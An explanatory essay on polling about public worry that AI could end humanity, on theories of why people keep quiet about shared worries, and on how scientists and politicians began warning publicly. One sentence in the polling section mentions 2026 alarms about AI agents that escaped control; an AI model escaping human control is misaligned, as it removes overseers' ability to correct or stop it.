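The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, tracks the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It jumped to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had spread, and was 50 percent in June 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults. Over the same period, YouGov's figure for extinction fell and then recovered.

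The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2024, at about the same time that concern about extinction was falling. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and more people chose that answer in 2024. So part of the drop in concern about extinction may reflect a broader decline in worry about AI that Pew's question didn't capture.

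General opinion stopped shifting in 2026. In September, 53 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. The summer's alarms about AI agents that escaped control came between the two polls, so they apparently did not change this expectation. Expectations about work had already worsened. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026.

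The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in spring and summer 2026, so its results are unusually good evidence of change. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent, far too much to be chance. That rise was about as big among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, so a different mix of respondents can't explain it. Within four months, many people turned against local data centres without changing their view of AI itself.

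All this suggests that opposition to data centres and expectations about jobs respond to what people can see or what they hear from their employers, while concern about extinction depends more on warnings, which come and go. But the two kinds of concern rose together in the spring of 2025, so a rise in concern about extinction doesn't by itself show that anyone has accepted the argument about loss of control.

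### More people name AI without being asked

YouGov tells people that AI might end the human race before asking how they feel about it, so the answers can't show whether they had already thought of the idea on their own. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has measured this since December 2022 with an open question. It asks Americans to name three things that might wipe out humanity in the coming century, starting with the most likely.

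The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as aware if any of their three answers is AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". Each survey has 300 participants recruited through Prolific, all US residents over 18 who speak fluent English. The Observatory published the results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk). The margins of error in the table follow from the sample sizes.

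| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

In the last change, the number of people naming AI rose from about 72 out of 300 to about 102 out of 300, or 10 points. The margin of error for that change is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.072, or about 7 points. If nothing had changed between two surveys, chance would produce a difference bigger than the margin only about one time in twenty. The true rise among people of this kind was probably between 3 and 17 points.

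The rise from 7 to 34 percent over the whole period is far too large to be chance. The Observatory's claim that "the curve is steepening" is much less certain. The share grew by about 0.45 points a month from April 2024 to December 2025, and by about 1.25 over the next eight months or so. But if the true rise in 2026 was only 3 points, the rate was about 0.4 points a month, no faster than before. The Observatory calls the steepening somewhat speculative. It also warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34 percent is not very meaningful on its own.

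#### What a panel of volunteers can show

Prolific's paid participants are likely to be younger than the average American and to spend more time online, and the Observatory doesn't report adjusting for this. For comparison, when YouGov gave Americans a list of possible causes of extinction in August 2025, 16 percent picked robots or AI. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI without a list. Recalling a cause should be harder than recognising it on a list, so people on Prolific must think of AI considerably more readily than the general public does. The estimate of "34% of the US public" is therefore almost certainly too high.

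A biased sample can still show a trend if the bias stays the same, but here it may have changed for two reasons. Many studies on Prolific are probably now about AI, so regular participants may have heard about its dangers sooner than other people. Some participants may also paste the question into a chatbot, which is quite likely to list AI among the causes of extinction, and few people could have done that in December 2022. Both problems would exaggerate the rise. Only a very large change in the bias could produce all of it, though, and a British series with a different method also shows a sharp increase.

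YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, but YouGov weights its samples, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the total matches the adult population. In the April 2026 poll, it weighted by gender, age, race, education, region and past votes, among other things. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measures, such as enjoying surveys. Annenberg and Pew avoid most of this problem by inviting randomly chosen people to join, but neither has a repeated question about extinction.

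Even with these doubts, the Observatory's series is useful because it measures how many people think of AI unprompted, which YouGov's can't. Between April 2023 and the spring of 2026, the share of Americans who told YouGov they were concerned hardly moved, while the share who thought of AI unprompted seems to have at least doubled. Both can be true because YouGov's question mentions the danger. Someone who had never heard of the danger in 2023 could say "somewhat concerned" on the spot, give the same answer three years later after reading a good deal about it, and appear not to have changed.

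### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023 there was almost no political divide in concern about AI causing human extinction. YouGov found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a short item from a Miami radio station, reports that in a July poll of voters, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans saw AI as a possible threat to the human race.

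By September 2026, concern had risen 19 points among liberals, to 61 percent, and fallen one point among conservatives, to 44 percent. A YouGov poll of the usual size includes perhaps 300 liberals, which gives a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the rise among liberals is too large to be sampling error. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be. Concern among conservatives probably wasn't steady throughout, since the national figure fell by ten points in between, but it ended about where it started.

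The split seems to be very recent. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes psychological tests and tools, studied 403 people in October 2025 and found that politics had no significant effect on how concerned they were about AI overall. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were concerned about extinction. Independents were the least concerned, at 38 percent, and the most likely to be unsure. Another YouGov poll from around that time, which asked about "a technology" ending the human race, found a slightly wider gap, with 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned. Some Democrats are moderates, so a gap measured by party could look smaller than one measured by ideology. But that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4 points in April and 17 in September, so most of the divide probably opened during the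 summer of 2026.

That timing counts against the simplest explanation, that people worry more when the other party holds the White House. President Trump had been in office for more than a year by April 2026, when the parties were still only 4 points apart. The explanation does fit the end points, since conservatives were very slightly more worried under President Biden and liberals are much more worried under Trump.

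Liberals may instead have come to dislike AI in general, which then affected their answers about extinction. Democrats do have more complaints about AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, and 80 percent of Democrats thought the government had regulated AI too little, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. But the parties differed less on AI's overall effect on the country, which 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected to be negative, and that gap had been slightly wider in the spring. If general dislike caused the split over extinction, it must have grown quickly after July. There is some sign that it did, since by late September YouGov found a 24-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the risks of AI very serious, with independents in between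 at 45 percent.

Liberals may also have heard more of the news. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But even if hearing about AI turned everyone from unconcerned to concerned, this 9-point difference could explain at most about half of the gap that YouGov found.

The timing best fits the explanation that people took their cue from politicians and commentators they already trusted. Voters often do this with unfamiliar issues, and if leading figures on the left took up the summer's warnings while those on the right played them down, their supporters' opinions would have diverged within weeks. No poll has tested this. A survey experiment could test it by showing people the same warning about AI, attributed to a Democrat for half of them and a Republican for the other half.

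People on both sides of the political divide have concerns about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose at least as fast among Republicans (from 39 to 54 percent) as among Democrats (from 57 to 69 percent). Forty-four percent of conservatives are concerned about extinction, about the same share as in the whole country in 2023.

### Britain and other countries

YouGov's British series began earlier than any American series that asks people to compare dangers. It asks Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov (2023), 5 percent chose robots or AI in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in June 2023. It was the only cause that more people chose in 2023 than in the previous year. Nuclear war was still the most common choice, at 55 percent.

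About one in ten Britons expected an event that would wipe out humanity in their lifetime, the same as the year before. Britons seem to have added AI to the list of things that could end the world without raising their estimate of the overall danger. But the share who thought the government should be making realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27 percent in 2016 to 44 percent in 2022 and 64 percent in 2023, about the same as the share for meteorites and volcanic eruptions.

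When Americans answered the same kind of question in August 2025, their answers were very similar to those Britons gave two years earlier. AI scored one point lower and nuclear war scored the same. British opinion has probably moved since then. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings, YouGov published an article titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

Polls that repeat a question about extinction are hard to find outside the United States and Britain, so wider comparisons rely on general attitudes to AI. The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compares the answers from 2022 and 2024. The share who saw more benefits rose by about 10 points in Germany and in France, by 8 in Canada and in Britain, and by 4 in the United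 States. In China it rose from 78 to 83 percent, about double the American figure, although Chinese people who take online surveys are more urban and better educated than the rest of the country.

In the Western countries, optimism grew during roughly the same years in which American concern about extinction fell. This makes it less likely that the American dip had a purely American cause, such as the 2024 presidential election. In Britain, too, general attitudes and fear of extinction moved in different directions. Britons became more positive about AI products between 2022 and 2024, but in the first part of that period the share who saw AI as a likely cause of human extinction more than doubled.

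## Why do people keep quiet about a worry that many share?

Ruth hasn't mentioned AI at work since her colleague joked about *The Terminator*. She took it to mean nobody else at the dental practice was worried, which is probably wrong. Quinnipiac University found more concern than excitement about AI in March 2026, and by September most Americans were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. If the practice is at all typical, several people there would tell a pollster they were concerned, perhaps including the colleague who joked.

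Social scientists have studied for a century how people can share an opinion without realizing that others hold it too. They have studied this for race, drinking, revolutions and climate change, but hardly at all for AI. Their theories can explain how silence about AI risk might arise, but not how much of it there is.

### Different reasons for saying nothing

Ruth may be afraid of looking foolish. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that laughter is a common first reaction, and that it happened on camera the first time the subject came up in the White House. Professionals may have more to lose. The article quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." The article gives no data on how common these fears are.

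Ruth hasn't told her daughter either, but her reason is that her daughter would believe her and lie awake worrying too. Unlike the fear of looking foolish, the fear of upsetting people affects those who expect others to take them seriously. It could matter a good deal for a danger that involves everyone's children, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Ruth mostly has nothing useful to say to her friends about AI. If one of them asked what anybody could do about it, she wouldn't know, and she couldn't explain how a system comes to have goals that nobody gave it. PauseAI thinks this lack of knowledge keeps many people from speaking up, especially politicians, who don't want to say something wrong in public. Housing costs are easier to talk about because most people can describe their own experience with a landlord.

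The reason for a person's silence matters. If Ruth learned that half her colleagues were worried, she would be less afraid of looking foolish, but she still wouldn't know what to do about AI or want to frighten her daughter. Most theories of silence are about the fear of looking foolish or unpopular, so they can explain only part of why people keep quiet.

### Misjudging what other people think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people hold a view but each thinks few others do. The psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924, and his student Daniel Katz soon found an example among college students. As *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) recounts, most white fraternity members told Katz they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted to keep them out. These students believed that most of the other members objected.

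The best-known modern example is a study of attitudes to alcohol, published in 1993. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked 132 Princeton students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the research, reports that students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. The same pattern appeared among another 242 students when the researchers varied the order of the questions, and among 94 students asked about a ban on beer kegs. The misperception was correlated with doing less about the issue and feeling more alienated, though the correlation can't show which came first.

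Miller had earlier used the same idea to explain why confused students don't ask questions in class. A student keeps her hand down because she is afraid of sounding stupid. She sees that nobody else has raised a hand and concludes that they all understood the lecture. Her mistake is to assume that the others are silent for a different reason than she is. Ruth makes the same mistake if she thinks her colleagues don't talk about AI because they aren't worried.

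People can't observe everyone in a large group, so they judge its opinion by its most visible members. Students at Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, apparently because the most liberal people on campus were also the loudest. Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who follows the subject online will mainly encounter people who are selling AI or predicting doom, and may conclude that hardly anyone is quietly worried.

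Even advocates seem to have underestimated public concern about AI. After a poll found 46 percent of Americans concerned about AI causing human extinction, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours called the figure surprisingly high in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. It suggested that it might not need to worry as much about sounding like "sci fi" as it had over the previous ten years. But the poll question named the danger, so an advocate who concluded that nearly half of Americans were privately alarmed would be overestimating their concern.

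### Silence and false agreement

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann explained how a mistaken belief about what others think can reinforce itself. According to her theory of the spiral of silence, published in 1974, people keep track of which opinions are gaining ground and speak up less when they think their own is losing, because they fear isolation. Other people then hear that opinion less often, think it is rarer than it is, and go quiet too. To test this, she asked people to imagine a long train journey with a passenger who held a particular view, and to say whether they would want to talk to that passenger about it.

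People who think others agree with them are, on average, only slightly more willing to speak. Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.1. It was stronger for some conversations with family, friends and neighbours, the kind Ruth avoids.

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who voice opinions they don't hold, which he called preference falsification. This misleads others more than silence does, because it gives them false evidence instead of none. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions can surprise nearly everyone. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes the situation as both persistent and fragile, since a regime that survives because people misjudge one another can collapse once they learn how many others oppose it.

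Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, fit honest speech, silence and falsification into one formula. A person can speak up for a new view (x = 1), speak up for the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest score:

u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is the practical benefit of the new view, and c is what the person loses by saying anything at all. The person's own view is y, and ỹ is what they believe others think on average. Both run from −1 for the old view to 1 for the new one. The score for staying silent is always zero. The weights k₁ and k₂ are how much the person cares about being true to themselves and about fitting in.

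Suppose the new view is that AI could end humanity. Suppose also that talking about it brings no practical benefit (b = 0), c is 0.2, and both weights are 0.5.

| Person | Own view | Belief about others | Score for voicing worry | Score for dismissing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, if she thinks the office is mostly dismissive | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.35 | Silence |
| Ruth, if she thinks the office is evenly split | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Voices worry |
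| A slightly worried colleague who thinks everyone else is scornful | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Dismisses it |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two consequences of the formula. Ruth can start speaking up without becoming more worried. And people who are only slightly worried are the most likely to say the opposite of what they think, because they give up little by hiding their worry. The colleague who joked about *The Terminator* might be one of them.

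### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment published in 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When all three people in the room were real participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, or 38 percent, according to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent.

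Yudkowsky applied the result to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thinks the students didn't want to look panicky, so each tried to appear calm while checking on the others, who were doing the same. He argues that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that everyone hears an alarm and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, would never have an equivalent alarm, because people could always dispute what each new sign meant.

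Yudkowsky believed that experts felt this pressure too. At a conference, he heard a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that such AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. He concluded that their earlier confidence had been partly a performance for the audience. He may be right, but the question is also hard to answer on the spot.

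Grace (2021) replies in *Beyond fire alarms* that the fear of looking frightened probably does make people too slow to act, but she doubts that they are waiting for an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks groups usually come to take a danger seriously as evidence builds up and a few people speak early despite the embarrassment. There doesn't seem to have been a single moment when it became acceptable to worry about climate change, the ozone hole or nuclear weapons. Grace also thinks evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment helps. For example, someone who seems to worry too much about their health is easier to believe when they have a reading from a medical device.

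Grace's account fits the years since then better. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose in steps from 7 to 34 percent, and no single event settled the matter. Yudkowsky could reply that people are still arguing about what the signs mean, as he predicted.

A more basic problem with using the experiment to explain silence about AI is that the participants may not have been hiding any worry. According to Grace, Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people who see others looking relaxed don't recognise the danger. Participants who stayed in the room tended to say they hadn't thought that what they saw was smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are worried and hide it, but if Latané and Darley are right, other people's calm stops them from becoming worried, and an anonymous poll would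 find no hidden worry.

Crowds are also less passive in some real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time, and this was more likely when more people were present. But a fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. AI risk is ambiguous like the smoke, so the smoke experiment is the closer comparison. The main difference is that the students had only a few minutes, while Ruth can go home, read more about AI and talk to a friend in private.

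### How similar groups end up silent or talking

Even if Ruth knew exactly how worried each of her colleagues was, she couldn't predict whether they would start talking about their worry. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains why using the idea of a threshold, which is the number of other people who must do something before a person will do it too. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he thought the idea also applied to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

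Imagine a town of 100 people who are all worried about AI. One of them will bring it up even if nobody else has, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for the other 99. The first person speaks, which is enough for the second, and those two are enough for the third. Eventually all 100 are talking.

If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but everybody else would be waiting for at least two people, so nobody would join in. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of people talking would fall from 100 to 1.

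The two towns are almost identical, but a visitor would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first was in a panic and that the second had one eccentric. Silence about AI is therefore weak evidence that people aren't worried, and a sudden burst of talk would be weak evidence that they had become more worried.

If F(x) is the share of people who will speak once a share x has spoken, and r(t) is the share who have spoken by time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The share stops growing when F(r) = r. Suppose 10 percent of people will speak without any encouragement, another 20 percent will speak once 10 percent have, and the rest will speak once 40 percent have. The share who speak rises from 10 to 30 percent and stays there. If the last group had been waiting for 30 percent instead, everyone would have spoken.

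You can't tell a person's threshold from how worried they are. Ruth is very worried but has a high threshold at work, while a colleague about to retire might be only slightly worried and not care what anyone thinks. Campaigners who ask British lawmakers to state their concern in public can therefore make progress by finding the few who don't mind going first, even if others are more worried.

Real groups are probably less fragile than Granovetter's example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that his model assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. They instead gave each person a probability of acting, p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and a lower m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, a person waiting for two others has a 45 percent chance of speaking when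 only one has. The second town has two such people, so there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of them speaks at that point. Macy and Evtushenko found that this much randomness made the outcomes far more predictable. It could even start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first.

One missing person is therefore unlikely to keep a real town silent, but a wide gap between the number who have spoken and the number others are waiting for still could. By the same formula, someone waiting for 40 percent of the group to speak has less than a one in a thousand chance of speaking when 5 percent have.

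Nobody has measured people's thresholds for talking about AI risk, so we don't know whether there is such a gap. In the model, each new speaker also makes it easier for the next to speak, but that may not hold for a subject that is becoming political. Liberals have recently become much more worried than conservatives, and if most of the people talking about AI and extinction are liberals, a worried conservative may find it harder to join in.

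### What happens when people learn the truth

The best evidence that people across an entire country can misjudge each other's opinions comes from research on climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate how many others were worried about climate change and supported four major policies against it. Polls showed that 66 percent were worried, but the average guess was 43 percent. Support for the policies was between 66 and 80 percent, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 percent. People in every state guessed too low, and so did Democrats, Republicans and independents.

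Some of this gap may have ordinary explanations. People who have no idea tend to guess 50 percent, which pulls the average guess below the true figure for any large majority, and many of the answers did cluster around 50. That can't be the whole explanation, because the averages were below 50. People may also tell pollsters that they care more about the climate than they really do. If so, some of the low guesses were closer to the truth than the poll results.

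People outside the United States make the same error. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries for *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*. In every country, respondents underestimated how many of their fellow citizens held such views. The gap ranged from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 points in Brazil.

They then gave participants the real figures for their own country and measured whether this made them more willing to live in greener ways, support climate policies or express their opinions. The figures had almost no effect. Only willingness to speak showed any sign of increasing, by 0.05 on a standardised scale, and the plausible range ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect could be zero. Sandra Geiger still recommends speaking up. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*,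 she says that silence makes it look as though other people don't care, which keeps the spiral going. Her experiment gives that advice little support, although hearing a friend speak may affect people more than reading a percentage.

Telling people how many others share their view has changed behaviour on other issues. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the married men they surveyed thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23 to 32 percent. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* cites this study as evidence that revealing people's real opinions changes behaviour rapidly, but that conclusion is too strong given the climate results.

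The difference may lie in what was stopping people. The Saudi men could do something specific straight away, and worry about what others would think was probably a large part of what held them back. Someone who learns that most Brazilians believe in climate change still has to pay for a new boiler to cut their emissions. Talking about AI risk is more like the Saudi case in that the only downside is possible embarrassment, though it is closer to the climate case for people who keep quiet because they have nothing useful to say.

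The study closest in subject to existential risk is *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, by Law, Young and Syropoulos. They asked about 500 Americans how far into the future their concern for people extended, counted in 25-year generations, and asked another 500 to guess the average answer.

| | Actual average | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Generations that deserve some moral concern | 28 | 21 |
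| Generations to consider in society's decisions | 17 | 13 |
| Generations to consider in government decisions | 16 | 13 |

Law and colleagues say Americans "drastically underestimate" one another's concern, but the differences are small compared with how much individual answers varied. The first group may also have exaggerated its concern, since caring about people 700 years from now sounds admirable and is easy to claim. The study didn't test whether telling people the real averages would change anything.

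### Errors that need no silence

Gavrilets and colleagues show that people can misjudge one another's views even if everyone speaks honestly. In their model, a person's own view can change quickly, but their belief about other people's views changes only as they see others behave differently, and few people do so at first. The gap between what people think and what they believe others think therefore grows for a while, then shrinks as more people change their behaviour. This means two surveys taken at different times could give opposite impressions of how badly people misjudge one another.

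In the simulations, the gap grew larger but closed sooner in permissive societies than in those that enforce their norms strictly. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that sharing accurate information works best in permissive societies, while strict ones need to make it safer to speak, for example through anonymity or legal protection. They chose the model's assumptions about culture mainly on theoretical grounds, and did not include the media or the fact that people's friends are not a representative sample of society.

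If the model is right, people should misjudge others' opinions about AI most where those opinions have changed most recently. Americans as a whole are about as concerned about extinction as they were in 2023, so they have had time to learn how concerned others are. Concern among liberals rose much more recently, so liberals may now be underestimating one another's concern, though nobody has checked.

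### The missing evidence on AI

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI, but no published survey seems to cover how many other people they think are worried that AI could end humanity, how often they talk about that risk, or what they expect would happen if they did. The claim that people are hiding a common fear of AI therefore rests on evidence about other topics and on campaigners' accounts of their own experience.

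Some people who keep quiet may have no fear to hide. Many of those who tell pollsters that AI will probably end humanity seem not to have thought about it much, and someone who first considers the idea when a pollster calls was not hiding it at work. It is also unclear how many Americans share the worry, because the answer depends on what a poll measures. An estimate of 30 percent is far too low by Quinnipiac's measure of concern but about right by The Argument's measure of how many think extinction is likely.

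A study could avoid that problem by asking people the same question about themselves and about others. Researchers would ask a representative sample of Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race, and then what percentage of Americans they think would say they were concerned. A small payment for accurate guesses would discourage people from defaulting to 50%. The researchers would also ask when each person last talked about the subject, and what reaction they would expect if they raised it tomorrow with a colleague or a close relative, such as laughter, distress or a question they couldn't answer.

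Half the participants, chosen at random, would then see the true figure. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask everyone whether they had talked about AI and extinction since. If 20 percent of the uninformed half had done so, and learning the figure raised that to 25 percent, the study would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Some people might hide their worry even from a pollster. To find out, researchers could show one group a list of four common worries and another group the same four plus AI, and ask each person only how many of the worries they share. The difference between the two averages gives the proportion who worry about AI, without anyone having to admit it. If that proportion were well above the proportion who admit the worry when asked directly, that would be good evidence of preference falsification.

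If people underestimated how many others share their worry, and those who saw the true figure talked more, fear of looking foolish would explain at least some of the silence. If they guessed about right and still said nothing, something else would have to explain it. Ruth might guess that 20 percent of people share her worry, learn that the figure is 45 percent, and bring up AI with her colleague again, but she still wouldn't tell her daughter.

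## How did scientists and politicians come to say it in public?

The first scientists and politicians to call AI a threat to humanity risked more than the slight embarrassment Ruth risks by bringing up AI at work, because their careers depend on other people taking them seriously. Most of those who spoke first were secure enough to take that risk, and campaigners later used their names to reassure people who were less secure.

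### Early dismissal

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, but the idea remained a side issue in AI research for decades. In 2009, the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their work. In its interim report, the panel was skeptical overall that machines would rapidly improve themselves or that people would lose control of them on a large scale.

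AI researchers had a particular reason to avoid grand claims. Funding had collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after the field promised too much. Anyone who warned that machines might overpower humanity was also implying that they would become extremely capable, which probably sounded like another such promise.

Some experts were more worried than the public discussion suggested. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when many people ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. The experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. Two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory or future of AI, so they were probably more interested in the question than most of their colleagues.

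### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

In spring 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent computer, to argue that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be a mistake. That October, Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

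Hawking and Musk got most of the headlines, but unlike them, Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors, had a reputation in AI research to lose. He had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and he was telling his colleagues that succeeding at their life's work could be a disaster.

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter didn't mention extinction, so researchers could support safety work without saying anything that might embarrass them. Google's director of research and the founders of DeepMind signed it, and Musk gave $10 million for the research.

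Many people still found the subject ridiculous. In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI. The warnings also helped bring about OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015, partly because they were afraid of what AI might do in the wrong hands.

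### The spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than the best existing one for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the letter, but no leading company paused. About a week later, a reporter at the White House asked about a warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people laughed.

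On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Hinton was 75 and had won the highest award in computing, so he didn't need another job. But he was publicly saying that part of him regretted the work that had made him famous, and some of his closest colleagues thought he was wrong. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. Campaigners have since been able to write "Nobel Prize winners" at the top of their statements, although the prize doesn't show whether his fears are justified.

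Politicians were slower to take in what the scientists meant. In a February 2015 blog post, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the sentence back to him and suggested that he might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs.

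Two weeks later, Altman, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Signing alongside so many eminent people was much less risky than leaving Google had been. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence to the European Parliament. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in October that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. In November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

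### Retreat and a bolder statement

Official interest did not keep growing. At an AI summit attended by world leaders in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that went further than the one from 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies who had signed in 2023 did not. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. Both risked annoying political allies, though such a broad list also made it harder to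 dismiss either as partisan. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. No government adopted the ban, but within two months some British members of Parliament were calling for one.

### What AI researchers believe

The scientists who speak in public may not represent their field, so surveys are a better guide to what ordinary researchers think. The most famous of these scientists also disagree about the risk. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award for their work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent, Bengio's as 20 percent and LeCun's as less than 0.01 percent.

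The most widely quoted survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant who answered about extinction saw one of three versions of the question.

| What might cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
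|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

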